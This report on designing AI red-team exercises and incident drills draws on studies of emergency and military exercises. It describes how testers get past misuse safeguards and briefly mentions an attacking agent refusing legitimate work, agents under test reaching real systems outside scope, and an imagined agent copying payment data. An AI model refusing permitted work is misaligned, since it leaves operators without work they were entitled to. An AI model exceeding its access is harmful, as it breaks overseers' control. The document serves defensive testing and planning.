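The choice of judges also affects the success rate, so two exercises with the same instructions and conversations could report different rates. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings, and a third person decided if the ratings were at least two points apart. For hate speech, annotators from the targeted group judged the rule broken in 50 percent of conversations, compared with about 40 percent for annotators from outside it. For stereotypes, the difference was small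 and could easily be chance.

STAR's random assignment supports comparisons within the exercise. The instructions combined race and gender, and the researchers found that the model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference. The instructions divided one risk into parts and did not give testers an unrelated second goal.

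### The number of objectives

Neither study compared attackers who differed only in how many objectives they had. Feffer and colleagues varied the risk named in the instructions and its description. In STAR, instructions about hate speech and stereotypes had an extra part, the demographic group, but they also covered different rules from the other instructions, so the rule itself could explain any difference in results. Weidinger and colleagues say that the mental load on testers limits how many parts an instruction can have, but they did not test where that limit lies.

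These experiments are evidence that wording and target selection can change results, but they leave open whether a second goal takes effort away from the first. To test this directly, researchers could randomly split testers into two groups with the same target risk, access and hours, and give one group an additional aim, such as collecting varied examples for a public report. They would then compare how many attempts each group made on the target risk and how many of those attempts succeeded.

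If 15 percent of attempts on the target normally succeed, such a test would need almost 700 independent attempts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 10 percent. AI attackers could make that many attempts cheaply. Human testers would cost much more, but only a test with them could show whether pay, fatigue or interest in the second aim draws people away from the first.

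## What studies of emergency exercises found about competing goals

Two recent reviews of emergency planning suggest that planners have not run that kind of trial either. But they have published accounts of exercises on disease outbreaks, terrorist attacks and other disasters, and several describe goals that conflicted.

### How a facilitator's help biases an evaluation

Dausey and colleagues ran their 31 tabletop exercises in 13 American states between 2003 and 2006, as part of four related projects. Each had between five and 44 participants, and the simulated threats included smallpox, plague and pandemic influenza. Every exercise aimed to train staff, build relationships between agencies or evaluate preparedness, and some had more than one of these aims. The researchers came to believe that organisers must decide which aim has priority, because each affects the design differently. They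 had initially assumed that a single exercise could achieve all three.

They illustrate this with a group that proposes a flawed response to an outbreak. In a training exercise, the facilitator should pause and help the group rethink its approach. In an evaluation, the same help may cause the evaluators to record a response that the group would not have reached alone. If the aim is to build relationships, even hinting at the mistake could embarrass someone in front of other agencies. These aims conflict over what the facilitator should do at that moment, so a longer exercise would not resolve the conflict unless the organisers used the extra time to hold the training separately.

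The researchers argue this from experience. They did not run the same exercise with and without help, so they could not measure how much help changes the result. Their own work shows how easily the two aims mix. A state commission had asked RAND to assess California's public health infrastructure, and smallpox exercises in seven local health departments were a key part of the assessment. Yet the facilitator took an active role in every smallpox exercise the researchers list for the western states. There may have been a good reason, since departments are easier to compare when a facilitator asks them all the same questions, but their answers were still prompted.

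Newer studies still mix training with assessment. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of exercises on treating casualties before they reach hospital. Seven trained people to make decisions in realistic scenarios. In four of those seven, researchers scored participants during the exercise, and facilitators also guided or coached them. Facilitators in this group of studies typically prompted participants when decision-making slowed, so the scores may partly measure the facilitators' help.

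### Too many goals, chosen too late

In *Planning and conducting crisis management exercises for decision-making*, Grunnan and Fridheim (2017) reviewed 12 Norwegian exercises, six civilian and six military, that they had planned and led between 2008 and 2015. Seven were discussions, and in the other five participants carried out parts of the response. They listed what had gone well and badly in each exercise, mainly from reports written afterwards, and then grouped the points that recurred.

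In their review, Grunnan and Fridheim found that some exercises had too many goals, including conflicting ones, and did not meet them all. They do not report how many exercises had this problem or which goals went unmet, so their review does not show that having too many goals makes an exercise miss its most important one.

Their most detailed example is a tabletop exercise with nearly 50 participants from ten organisations. The organisers set clear goals early, which the researchers count as a strength, but too many of those goals were specific to individual organisations. The exercise also tried to cover both strategic and tactical questions, and to combine discussion with realism.

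When a client took too long to choose the goals, the planners had too little time left to work out the details. Clients also often wanted to do too much in the time available, which in some cases was only two hours. Simulated news coverage was particularly demanding, because a large media component could end up driving the whole exercise. Grunnan and Fridheim advise clients to decide whether the news coverage is a main goal or just a way to liven up the scenario.

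The order of topics may matter as well as their number. Dausey and colleagues warn that participants and facilitators may have less energy in the later stages of an exercise, which can make an organisation look less capable than it is. If the most important question comes at the end of a long session, fatigue may partly explain a weak answer.

### Moderators, group size and the choice of scenario

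In Grunnan and Fridheim's experience, the moderator could determine whether a discussion succeeded or failed. Weak moderators let the group drift onto irrelevant subjects or spend too long on trivia. Some moderators let the first speaker go on at length, while others stepped in early, and either choice set the standard for the rest of the discussion.

With 30 to 50 participants, splitting into groups of five to eight and then having each group present to everyone worked well. Discussion was livelier in the small groups, and everyone took part. A plenary discussion worked well with 10 to 15 people. With more, participants sat too far apart and some began talking to the moderator instead of to one another. These figures are rules of thumb from two experienced planners, who did not run tests to compare group sizes.

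Who takes part in an exercise can matter as much as how many do. Dausey and colleagues found that people may be less willing to take risks or make mistakes in front of certain colleagues. One remedy is to bring in some participants later, as might happen in a real emergency. When the researchers tried this, notably with police, the feedback was generally critical because participants felt they had lost chances to learn and build a team. Making discussion more candid or realistic can therefore make it harder to build relationships.

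The scenario can also distract participants from the purpose of an exercise. A realistic outbreak often raises questions about laboratory samples, hospital beds, quarantine, the press and politicians all at once. Dausey and colleagues therefore planned their influenza exercises by first meeting local stakeholders to choose the issues, including disease surveillance, hospital capacity and antiviral drugs, and then writing a scenario that would raise them. They also recommend giving participants a specific decision and a time limit. For example, a facilitator might ask whether to close the schools now, and keep the group on that question until it decides.

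Both studies stress detail, but they differ on realism. Dausey and colleagues report that even an outdated hospital name can distract participants and undermine an exercise's credibility. The Norwegian planners used somewhat unrealistic scenarios in their tabletops without complaints, but generic ones caused more trouble. Participants in one exercise dismissed a vague scenario with remarks such as "this will never happen". An unlikely crisis therefore seems acceptable in a discussion-based exercise as long as participants recognise the details and have a specific problem to solve.

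### Two reviews of the research

*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* is a 2025 rapid review of 15 studies, most of which describe exercises with several aims, such as training people while assessing their performance. It advises organisers to choose a primary aim early and to limit the number of aims so that they do not conflict. It cites only one study for the warning about conflicting aims. That study covers a card-based tabletop exercise, and the review also lists it as an example of an exercise with several aims.

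The review does not independently confirm the earlier experience, because Dausey and colleagues' paper is one of its 15 studies and one of the three it cites for choosing a primary aim. Ten of the 15 studies describe a single exercise, and only six of the 15 gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. Many organisers combine aims, perhaps because bringing busy officials together twice is expensive. This suggests that they see practical benefits, but it doesn't show that combining aims works.

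The review suggests one way to combine aims with less conflict. Four of the studies held educational sessions before the tabletop exercise. Participants can then learn the plan first, and the facilitator has less need to explain it during the exercise. The evaluation may still be unfair, particularly if the session has just given participants the answers.

Prashanth and colleagues argue that an exercise's purpose, facilitation and evaluation must match. They sort their 13 studies into three types. Two studies had individuals rehearse a procedure for deciding which casualties to treat first, seven trained people to make decisions, and four tested coordination between organisations. Facilitators of the procedure rehearsals followed scripts and used standard scoring guides. Experts or teams from several agencies ran the coordination exercises, and researchers were more likely to look for changes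 in the organisations afterwards.

This scheme helps explain why one method does not suit every tabletop, but it is weak evidence that matching improves results. The reviewers developed the categories after reading the studies and distinguished them partly by the outcomes each study measured, so some of the match between purpose and evaluation is built in. They also assigned each study to a single type, so the scheme cannot show what happens when one exercise has two purposes.

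One British study in the review does link an exercise to a real emergency. In the exercise, 125 people, including hospital staff and emergency planners, rehearsed the response to a suicide bombing and a firearms attack. Participants later used what they had learned when responding to the Manchester Arena bombing, and the study reported improvements in how ambulances and hospitals distributed casualties. The exercise closely resembled the event, which may have helped. But it also tested coordination across a whole system, so the case is not evidence that narrow exercises work better than broad ones.

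### TOPOFF 3, a very large exercise with an official review

The American government's Top Officials exercises, known as TOPOFF, combined many more aims. Congress required a series of them to prepare the country for large terrorist attacks. The third ran from 4 to 8 April 2005 and simulated a plague attack in New Jersey, and a chemical attack and explosion in Connecticut. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of the Top Officials 3 Exercise* (2005), 27 federal, 30 state and 44 local agencies and 156 private organisations took part. Britain and Canada held linked exercises at the same time.

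The organisers had five broad goals, including improving the response to attacks, setting performance standards and strengthening partnerships with companies and other countries. They selected four objectives, on incident management, intelligence, public information and evaluation. The incident management objective was both to test existing procedures and to improve officials' performance through practice, although Dausey and colleagues' experience suggests that these two aims can conflict.

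The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) inspectors concluded that the objectives were "addressed and met". They also found a fundamental lack of understanding, at all levels of government, of the new National Response Plan and the incident management system behind it. Both conclusions can be true because the organisers had worded the objectives as procedures to test, and an exercise meets such an objective by holding the test, even if the participants do badly. Meeting the objectives was therefore weak evidence of whether the country was ready.

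Participants confused the roles of two senior federal officials, and some used older plans. The government had released the new plan only three months earlier, and the older plans officially remained in force during the changeover. The poor results were therefore weak evidence about the new plan's quality.

The size of the exercise may have contributed. The inspectors thought its complexity may have discouraged some agencies from engaging early, and some did not settle their roles until a few months before it began. Participants also complained that large federal resources arrived unrealistically early. The exercise lasted only five days, and the government would not really have opened its joint field offices until the sixth or seventh, so organisers could include those offices only by making the exercise less realistic.

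Still, TOPOFF 3 exposed the weakness in its central subject. A smaller exercise might have missed it, since some of the confusion arose only when different agencies had to work together. The government had little time to act on the finding, because Hurricane Katrina struck in August, less than five months after the exercise, and the inspectors did not publish their review until November. Government Executive's *Exercise months before Katrina showed gaps in response* (2005) pointed out that Katrina was the first real catastrophe in which responders used the new plan.

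The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Efforts To Address Lessons Learned* (2009) found that the department had not shared lessons from the series with a broad national audience, and recommended that it fully implement its programme for correcting faults. These failures came after the exercises, so having fewer exercise goals would not have prevented them.

### Millennium Challenge 2002: demonstrating and assessing

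Millennium Challenge 2002, a military exercise held three years earlier, shows more clearly how one purpose can undermine another. It set an American force, called Blue, against an imaginary enemy, called Red. The official *Millennium Challenge 2002 final report* describes more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations, with both live and simulated forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the cost at $250 million and reported that the Air Force ran its own experiment within the exercise.

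The exercise directive gave the purpose as to "demonstrate and assess" a new concept for fighting a war quickly. An assessment needs an enemy that can make the concept fail, while a demonstration is easier if the enemy behaves as expected. The senior mentor of the Red force, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, listed restrictions on his side in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) and rated how much each would affect the assessment. Four of them were:

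| Restriction on Red | Controllers' reason | Rated effect |
|---|---|---|
| No major attacks at night except in response to Blue | Too few Blue staff and simulation operators | Significant |
| No interference with Blue's forces as they arrived | Blue could not adjust its orders during that period | Moderate |
| Limits on hiding who controlled Red's forces at the start | Blue's civilian agencies lacked staff to respond | Significant |
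| No shooting down of an airliner in Blue's service | The computer handling Blue's deployment could not stop its run | Moderate to significant |

Together, these reasons protected Blue's plan from events that might have disrupted it, although most were practical and none in the table was an open wish to let Blue win.

The best-known dispute followed a simulated missile attack on Blue's fleet. A retired naval officer judged that Blue had lost several major warships and amphibious ships, but the controllers ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of those types. According to the memo, they based the ruling on the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue the exercise. Later, the exercise director began giving instructions directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, partly so that the simulated battle would match events involving live forces. Van Riper argued that Blue then no longer faced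 an enemy that could think and adapt.

Van Riper commanded Red in the exercise, so he was not a neutral witness. But Joint Forces Command, which sponsored the exercise, acknowledged in its own post-mortem that constraints on Red had eventually made the ending scripted and ensured a Blue victory.

The controllers had a reasonable argument for restoring the ships, because thousands of people had assembled and ending play after one attack would have wasted their time and left other questions untested. Evaluators can still assess the concept fairly if they keep the original loss as a result and treat later play as a separate trial, but judging the concept by what happened after the ships were restored would be misleading.

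### Satisfied participants and missing evidence

Officials sometimes lose sight of an exercise's purpose because they mainly want to be seen holding it. For *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* (2025), Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues interviewed 23 Iranian health managers from ten provinces. Some described exercises as performances to satisfy officials, and one said that managers attended only to get their names on the list of participants. Another said that organisers sometimes repeated an exercise a year later without using the earlier results to set new objectives. The researchers asked specifically about obstacles, so the interviews cannot show how common these failings are.

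The organisers of the second TOPOFF exercise announced it in advance to improve learning and build relationships. Participants at all levels called this approach enormously valuable, according to the official summary in *Top Officials (TOPOFF)*. Their praise is poor evidence that they would cope with an unannounced attack, and a participant who made useful contacts might praise the exercise even if it had neglected its main risk.

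Of the 13 studies that Prashanth and colleagues reviewed, ten measured participants' reactions and ten measured what they had learned, often with knowledge tests or questionnaires about their own confidence. Only two measured behaviour after the exercise, and three measured results for an organisation. The only randomised trial involved 83 paramedic students, and the review does not present it as a test of competing goals.

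Organisations' reports on their own exercise activities can also be unreliable. When GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined a government-wide exercise called Forward Challenge 06, agencies could not substantiate many of the activities they had reported. GAO blamed this partly on a lack of guidance about what to document, so the activities may well have taken place. Without records, nobody can tell how much of an exercise was devoted to its main purpose.

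### Which findings should carry over to AI incidents

The conflict between training and evaluation should carry over fully to AI exercises, because it does not depend on the type of emergency. Facilitators may be even more tempted to help, since few people have handled a serious AI incident. Many AI response plans are also new, so a company could repeat TOPOFF 3's mistake of testing a plan that staff have barely read.

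The findings on moderators and group size probably apply to any discussion around a table. They may be less useful for a team that handles incidents over video calls or in a chat channel, where physical distance between participants does not matter. They also do not show how many people a company needs to contain an incident rather than discuss one.

Findings about pace need more caution when applied to AI exercises. Dausey and colleagues' scenarios typically began with one or more reports of illness, and some then covered days or weeks of an outbreak. In a real outbreak, health officials would also have time to debate closing schools. An AI agent might copy a customer database in minutes, so a tabletop that pauses for a 20-minute discussion could remove the time pressure that is the main difficulty. Grunnan and Fridheim found that jumps forward in time worked well when small groups were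 discussing a well-defined problem, but a jump in an AI exercise could skip the only period in which staff might have stopped the agent.

Evaluators may also find it harder to recognise a good response in an AI exercise. Public health officials know roughly how smallpox spreads, although even their field lacks agreed standards for judging preparedness. If an AI agent has copied itself to unknown machines, experts may disagree about whether to disconnect the network at once or first watch where the agent goes. Even an exercise with one goal would give an unreliable result if nobody could judge the response.

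For incidents with an adaptive attacker, Millennium Challenge may be a better guide than the public health exercises, because a criminal using an AI agent, unlike a virus, might study the response plan and look for a way round it. If controllers keep the simulated agent on the one server that staff know how to isolate, staff can practise isolating it, but the company will not find out whether they could contain an agent that moved.

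## Designing a red-team exercise around one risk

Planners can keep a red-team exercise on one risk through its objectives, instructions, pay and rules. Most of these methods come from security practice. Few people have compared exercises with and without them, so the case for them rests on experience and on reasoning about how they work.

### One question that a decision depends on

SpecterOps' *How to Set Red Team Objectives that Produce Value* (2026) recommends a single primary objective for each engagement. The client then chooses the focus while negotiating the scope, rather than leaving the testers to choose among two or three objectives after work has begun. The team starts on secondary objectives only once it has resolved the primary one, and explores further areas if time allows. This order keeps other work from taking hours away from the primary objective.

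The objective should be specific enough for the team to know when it has an answer. "Test our AI chatbot" is too broad. SpecterOps would ask whether a user with standard access could reach other users' conversations or run code on the supporting infrastructure. That is better, but it combines two questions, and a client following SpecterOps's own rule would choose one.

The result of a red-team exercise should change a decision. SpecterOps suggests asking what the organisation would do if the red team succeeded, and dropping the objective if nothing would change. Planners should also ask what the organisation would do if the red team failed, because a company that would hold back its model either way doesn't need the test.

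The team can settle the primary objective with one confirmed success, but if its attempts keep failing, it must complete all the planned attempts first. Secondary objectives therefore get the most time when the system fails early, and may get none when the safeguards hold. An organisation that needs a secondary result should pay for that work separately.

SpecterOps sells red-team services, and its evidence is anecdotes from its own engagements. In one, people at the client ended up with different ideas of what the test was meant to prove. In others, access problems and unclear priorities could use up days. These problems are believable, but the company gives no counts or comparison with engagements that had several objectives.

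### Fixing the actor, access, path and severity

A threat model turns the exercise's question into criteria for accepting or rejecting an attempt. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how exact a threat model can be. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper presents one for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards.

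The threat model assumes a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A misuse attempt counts only if this person spends more than two weeks on it. Specialists narrow a broad category, such as cyberattacks, to one path, such as writing a computer virus. They then write a representative set of requests for the help a novice on that path would want. Testers cannot substitute an easier harm, such as an insult or a stereotype, because it would not answer any of those requests.

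Planners can define the objective too narrowly. SpecterOps warns that a team told to obtain administrator credentials may miss a simpler route to the confidential data. The threat model should therefore specify what the attacker has to achieve, but not how a tester gets past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues let their testers paraphrase a request, break it up or submit anything else to obtain the target information.

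The exercise also needs a written rule for rating severity. In STAR, Google DeepMind's 2024 exercise, Weidinger and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rules. Some also blamed the tester rather than the model when the tester had tricked the model into a harmful reply. Working instructions are just as useful to a criminal when they appear in a short story, so a misuse test should count fiction that contains them as a violation.

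Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards. An answer with a high grade may still add little risk if the same information is easy to find elsewhere, so their full risk estimate subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

Planners should settle the threat model before choosing red-teaming tools, because CSET found that these tools have threat models built in. A tool that tests whether an outsider can trick an office assistant into emailing confidential files will not fully show whether the assistant might destroy infrastructure on its own.

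The team also needs people who understand the harm. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting chemists or virologists about weapons, and psychologists or sociologists about psychological and social harms. Someone who is good at evading safeguards may not be able to tell a working answer from a plausible one, so their grades may measure something other than the main risk. STAR used medical professionals and fact-checkers to judge conversations in their fields, but the comparison it reported was between demographic groups, so it is not evidence of how much professional knowledge improves the grades.

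AI teams have recorded little about how well threat models work. Using an earlier review, Sinha and colleagues found that none of 99 papers on AI red-teaming reported a pre-engagement stage, when a team and its client normally agree on the scope.

### Reserving attempts for the target

Even with a good threat model, testers may spend most of their time on whichever part of the risk is easiest. Parameterised instructions prevent this by having software fill in the blanks of a template differently for each attempt. In an exercise on one risk, the template would keep the harm constant and vary the stage of the attacker's plan or the type of user. STAR's testers largely followed such instructions, although no controlled comparison shows that they did so because of the format.

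Each extra blank in the instructions leaves fewer attempts for each combination of options. Weidinger and colleagues point out that getting reliable results for every combination requires a sample that grows with the product of the number of options in each blank. With four stages, five types of user and three styles of attack, there are 60 combinations, so 600 attempts would allow only ten for each. Rigid instructions may also stop specialists from using what they know, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest that specialists treat them as starting points.

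A quota is looser, setting how much work each part of the target must get but leaving the method to the tester. Clymer and colleagues describe an optional scoring rule that works like a quota, in which a tester's score is the number of requests fulfilled in their weakest category. Someone who fulfils ten requests in one category and none in another scores zero, so extra successes in an easy category don't raise the score. They have not tested the rule, and it might discourage a tester who is stuck on one category and gets no credit for progress elsewhere.

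The target risk also needs a minimum number of attempts, because a large total can include only a few on any one harm. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes an AI agent, built by the security firm Dreadnode, that carried out 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours. The attacks covered 68 goals, or about ten attacks per goal. If one of those goals were the target risk and all ten attacks on it failed, the 95 percent upper bound on the attack success rate would still be about 26 percent.

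Only attempts on the target risk should count towards the minimum, so someone has to check the logs for testers drifting to other risks. The target risk also needs its own score, so that results for other risks don't dilute it. After each conversation, STAR's testers recorded whether the model had broken the assigned rule and whether it had broken any other. Adding these two questions to a form takes almost no effort.

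Open exploration should also have its own hours, and preferably its own testers. Reserving those hours keeps exploration from being dropped when the main work overruns, and capping them at, say, 10 percent of the total keeps an interesting discovery from taking over the exercise. SpecterOps notes that skilled testers make unexpected findings along any path, which is a reason to keep the share small. The 10 percent figure is a judgement, since no experiment has established the best split.

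### Trying out the wording

An automated attack can fail because the attacking model refuses to carry it out. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a co-author of Dreadnode's paper, told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes declined legitimate work because its underlying model treated the operator's goal as harmful. In their 2026 simulation, Feffer and colleagues switched off their attacking model's reasoning mode because it had produced refusals. Counting these refusals as failed attacks makes the target look safer than the exercise has shown it to be.

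A refusal by the target is a real result, but it may apply only to one wording of the request. In the simulation, naming a severe harm seemed to trigger refusals in one well-guarded model, and a determined attacker would rephrase the request. Planners can write three or four versions of the instructions, run a small batch of attempts with each and read the logs before committing the main budget. This helps them avoid wasting the effort set aside for that target on poorly worded instructions.

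Planners should choose between the versions by comparing only attempts and successes on the target risk. They should also leave the pilot out of the final score, because the winning version may have won partly by luck. Whether a pilot improves an exercise, especially one with human testers, remains untested.

### Paying testers to find the target harm

Paying testers a bonus for every finding draws them to harms that are easy to find. Clymer and colleagues avoid much of this problem by tying the bonus to the estimated risk on one path.

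They record how many requests each tester fulfils and how long the tester spends evading the safeguards. Suppose that a misuse attempt requires r requests, that a novice makes Q of them a day, and that getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) days. Without safeguards, the novice reaches a certain chance of success, P₀, after r/Q days. The model assumes that with safeguards the novice's chance, P₁, reaches the same level only after the extra time:

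P₁(r/Q + E(r)) = P₀(r/Q).

For example, a novice who makes three requests a day needs 20 days to make 60 requests. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to get as far, and the developer estimates how many novices would persist for that long. The faster testers evade the safeguards, the higher the estimated risk. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so a developer should not give much weight to small differences between testers' scores.

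Contractors in the example earn a flat wage plus a bonus for raising their risk score. Members of the public can join a bounty programme that pays only for fulfilled requests. Because all the requests concern the same path, neither group earns anything extra for finding an unrelated harm. Contractors also earn their wage for careful searches that find nothing, which a bounty would not pay for.

Testers may still start with the easiest requests in the set. Clymer and colleagues accept this because a real novice would have less freedom to choose, so the test errs towards overstating the risk. But an organisation that cares most about one hard step would do better to base the bonus on the weakest category.

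The developer in the example also drops contractors who perform much worse than the rest, to keep the others motivated. That could backfire, because someone working on a slow, difficult attack may have no results for weeks. Reading the logs before dropping anyone would help the developer tell that person from someone who has stopped trying.

The contractors hold no equity in the developer. A contractor who owned shares would gain when the model went on sale, and so would have a reason not to find a flaw that would delay the sale. A testing firm that hopes for repeat business may feel the same pressure less strongly. Clymer and colleagues have not tried these arrangements on real testers, but the arrangements fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

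### Rules that mark the boundary

The rules of engagement mainly protect people outside the exercise. According to Sinha and colleagues, the rules should set the scope, threat model and red lines, say who will disclose any flaws and when, and give legal protection to testers who act in good faith. The host defines the outcomes it wants, and the red team keeps to those goals and the agreed limits.

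Restrictions on testers can also weaken the evidence on the target. If a criminal could open new accounts with stolen identity documents but the testers may not, the testers' failure to open accounts proves little. Clymer and colleagues propose that experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers cannot use. Planners can prepare for this adjustment by comparing each prohibition with the threat model and noting any that a real attacker would ignore.

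In 2026, AI agents being tested by Anthropic, OpenAI and outside evaluators reached real systems that were not part of the tests, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. A test environment can fail to enforce a correctly written scope.

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that these include strict network allowlists, which list the only destinations an agent may contact, and a way to stop an agent quickly. Under these practices, developers should also expect agents to find mistakes in the controls, assess the risks before a test starts, and begin only when their leadership is satisfied.

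The practices are voluntary. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they are based on established methods for cybersecurity incidents and on NIST's experience running secure tests.

SC Media's column, an opinion piece, also recommends a dated record of each test run, with the version of the environment, the network policy and the safeguards in force. An organisation could later use this record to check whether a fault affected its own tests. It could also check whether testers faced the safeguards it planned to release, which bears directly on the target risk.

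### From "test our assistant for harm" to a scope sheet

Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose assistant and its managers ask a red team to "test our assistant for harm". The planners ask which finding would stop the release. The managers are most worried that the assistant will help inexperienced criminals impersonate a bank and persuade its customers to transfer money.

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out a step-by-step plan for such an assessment. The institute also provides a template of questions that planners could adapt. The example sheet below and all its figures are invented.

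| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the assistant next month, or delay it to improve the safeguards |
| Primary question | Can a novice get usable help with every stage of a bank-impersonation scam within 12 hours of trying? |
| Actor | One person with no experience of fraud and $500 to spend |
| Access | An ordinary paid account and the public web |
| Path | Choosing victims, writing messages, answering victims' doubts, receiving the money |
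| Severity | Help that a novice could use as it stands and could not find in an hour on the web; fiction counts |
| Requests | Twelve, with three for each stage |
| Success | Usable help with at least two of the three requests at every stage |
| Team | Twenty testers skilled at evading safeguards, who work separately; two fraud specialists, who write the requests and grade the answers |
| Minimum effort | Forty conversations per tester on the target, with at least ten on each stage |
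| Pay | An hourly wage, plus a bonus based on the tester's weakest stage; no shares in the company |
| Boundary | A test copy of the assistant with no outside connections, and invented victims only; testers may read the web but may not contact anyone |
| Secondary objective | Find out which safeguard worked or failed; begin only after answering the primary question |

The 12-hour limit comes from the threat model. The specialists estimate that the assistant would save a novice about 12 hours of work, so a novice who spent longer than that getting past the safeguards would save no time. This reasoning fails if one person finds a reusable method and posts it online, so the specialists must also judge whether a novice could copy any method a skilled tester discovers.

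A campaign succeeds only if the tester gets help at every stage, so testers cannot rely on the easiest one. A tester who gets all three answers for each of the first three stages but none for the last has nine of the 12 answers, and the campaign still fails.

The planners divide 400 expert hours as follows:

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Threat model, requests and comparison with web searches | 40 |
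| Pilot of four versions of the instructions | 20 |
| Twenty campaigns of 12 hours each | 240 |
| Open exploration by other testers | 40 |
| Grading and reproducing successes | 40 |
| Report | 20 |

Each tester submits one final answer per request, so the specialists have at most 240 answers to grade. Grading them at six minutes each takes 24 hours and leaves 16 hours for second opinions and for reproducing any success.

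The stopping rule allows three outcomes. The answer is yes as soon as one campaign succeeds and someone outside it reproduces the result from the log. The company then stops the remaining campaigns and uses their hours for the secondary objective. The answer is no only if all 20 campaigns meet the minimum effort and none succeeds. Any other result is inconclusive, and the company cannot treat it as a no. Any contact with a system outside the boundary stops the test at once, and only the manager who approved the exercise may restart it.

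Twenty failed campaigns would be fairly weak reassurance, because the upper bound on the share of comparable testers who would succeed would still be about 14 percent. Lowering that bound to 5 percent would take 59 failed campaigns, or 708 hours of testing. The managers should decide before the exercise whether 14 percent is low enough for a release.

Stopping at the first success also inflates the estimated success rate. If the campaigns run one after another and the third succeeds, the estimate is one in three, or 33 percent. With a true rate of 10 percent, estimates made this way would average about 25 percent. The report should instead say that a tester succeeded, how long it took and how many campaigns had finished by then.

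The report opens with the primary question, the answer and the decision that follows. It then gives the results for the target, including the number of completed campaigns and a breakdown by stage. Findings from open exploration go in a separate table, and the report doesn't combine them with the target results into an overall success rate.

The report also includes the testers' instructions. If the exact wording would help criminals, the company can instead describe the instructions by features such as length, examples and definitions of harm, as Feffer and colleagues suggest.

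CSET warns that long logs can overwhelm readers. The company should therefore publish a summary and keep the full logs for trusted reviewers, along with the run record and a list of any rules that limited the testers.

The specialists, not an AI judge, confirm every serious finding. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) reports that a buyers' guide from OWASP, a software security organisation, treats human checks of severe findings as a core expectation. More than half of the evaluation tools CSET examined used AI to score answers. CSET found no discussion in those tools' documentation of how reliable the scores were, which is a reason for caution about automated judges.

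The summary might read: "Twenty testers tried for 12 hours each. None got usable help with all four stages, but eleven got usable help with writing messages." Under the agreed rule, the company can release the assistant. But a fraudster who can manage the other three stages alone needs help only with the messages, so before releasing it, the managers should ask the specialists whether a complete novice was the right attacker to assume in the threat model.

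## Designing an incident drill around one risk

Players in an incident drill respond to every event in the scenario, so each one takes up some of their time. Planners who want to keep a drill on one risk can start with the harm they fear and work back to the messages that players will receive, rather than start with a dramatic scenario and look for objectives that fit it.

### From the risk back to the inject

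In this invented example, an online retailer uses an AI agent to issue refunds and correct customer records overnight. Its managers worry that the agent might do something they never authorised. They can design a drill for this risk in five steps.

| Step | Question for the planners | The retailer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target risk | Which harm are we testing for? | The agent exceeds its authority and copies customers' payment details to an outside account |
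| Capability | What must staff be able to do about it? | Cut off all of the agent's access quickly, and keep it cut off |
| Decision | Which choice shows whether they can? | Whether to stop the agent before anyone knows why it is copying, although this also stops refunds |
| Inject | What news forces that choice? | An alert that the agent has created an access token, a kind of digital key, that nobody approved |
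| Behaviour | What can an observer record? | When the manager gives the order, and when the agent stops copying |

The decision should be difficult. If stopping the agent did the retailer no harm, everyone would stop it at once, and the drill would show only how fast an engineer can type the command. The behaviour should be visible to observers, such as the manager giving the order. Two observers can both write down the minute in which that happened, even if they disagree about whether they saw good teamwork.

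Emergency planners keep their injects in a table called the master scenario events list. Under *HSEEP*, each entry should include the time, sender, recipient, message, expected response and the exercise objective it serves. Planners can therefore spot an inject with no purpose before the exercise starts. However, an inject can serve any of the exercise's objectives, so planners with ten objectives can justify almost any inject. A stricter rule is to keep only the injects that serve the primary objective and cut the rest or move them to another exercise.

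Planners can connect almost any inject to a drill's main objective, so they should ask how removing it might change the answer to the drill's main question. In an IT Brew article on tabletop exercises, Hurley quotes a consultant whose injects for energy companies include a chief information officer stuck in a lift. If only that executive can authorise a shutdown, the inject belongs in a containment drill, because the team has to get permission some other way. Otherwise it takes up time without testing containment.

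### What official guidance recommends

American and British guidance supports most of this method, though none of it limits an exercise to one objective. The current American doctrine came out on 5 February 2020, according to FEMA's *NIMS Alert 03-20* (2020).

NIST's guidance on exercises for computer incidents is much older. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) is for single organisations that want to practise their IT plans. NIST's document history lists no later edition. The guide predates AI agents, but its age matters less than it would in a technical manual because it mostly covers people and plans.

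The UK Resilience Academy's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* is the newest of the three. The Cabinet Office published it in September 2024, and the UK Resilience Academy took over its web page in February 2025 without issuing a new edition. Departments do not have to follow it.

| Guidance | Objectives | Scenario | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HSEEP* | A reasonable number, each tied to a capability | Chosen after the objectives; plausible and challenging | Planners normally do not play |
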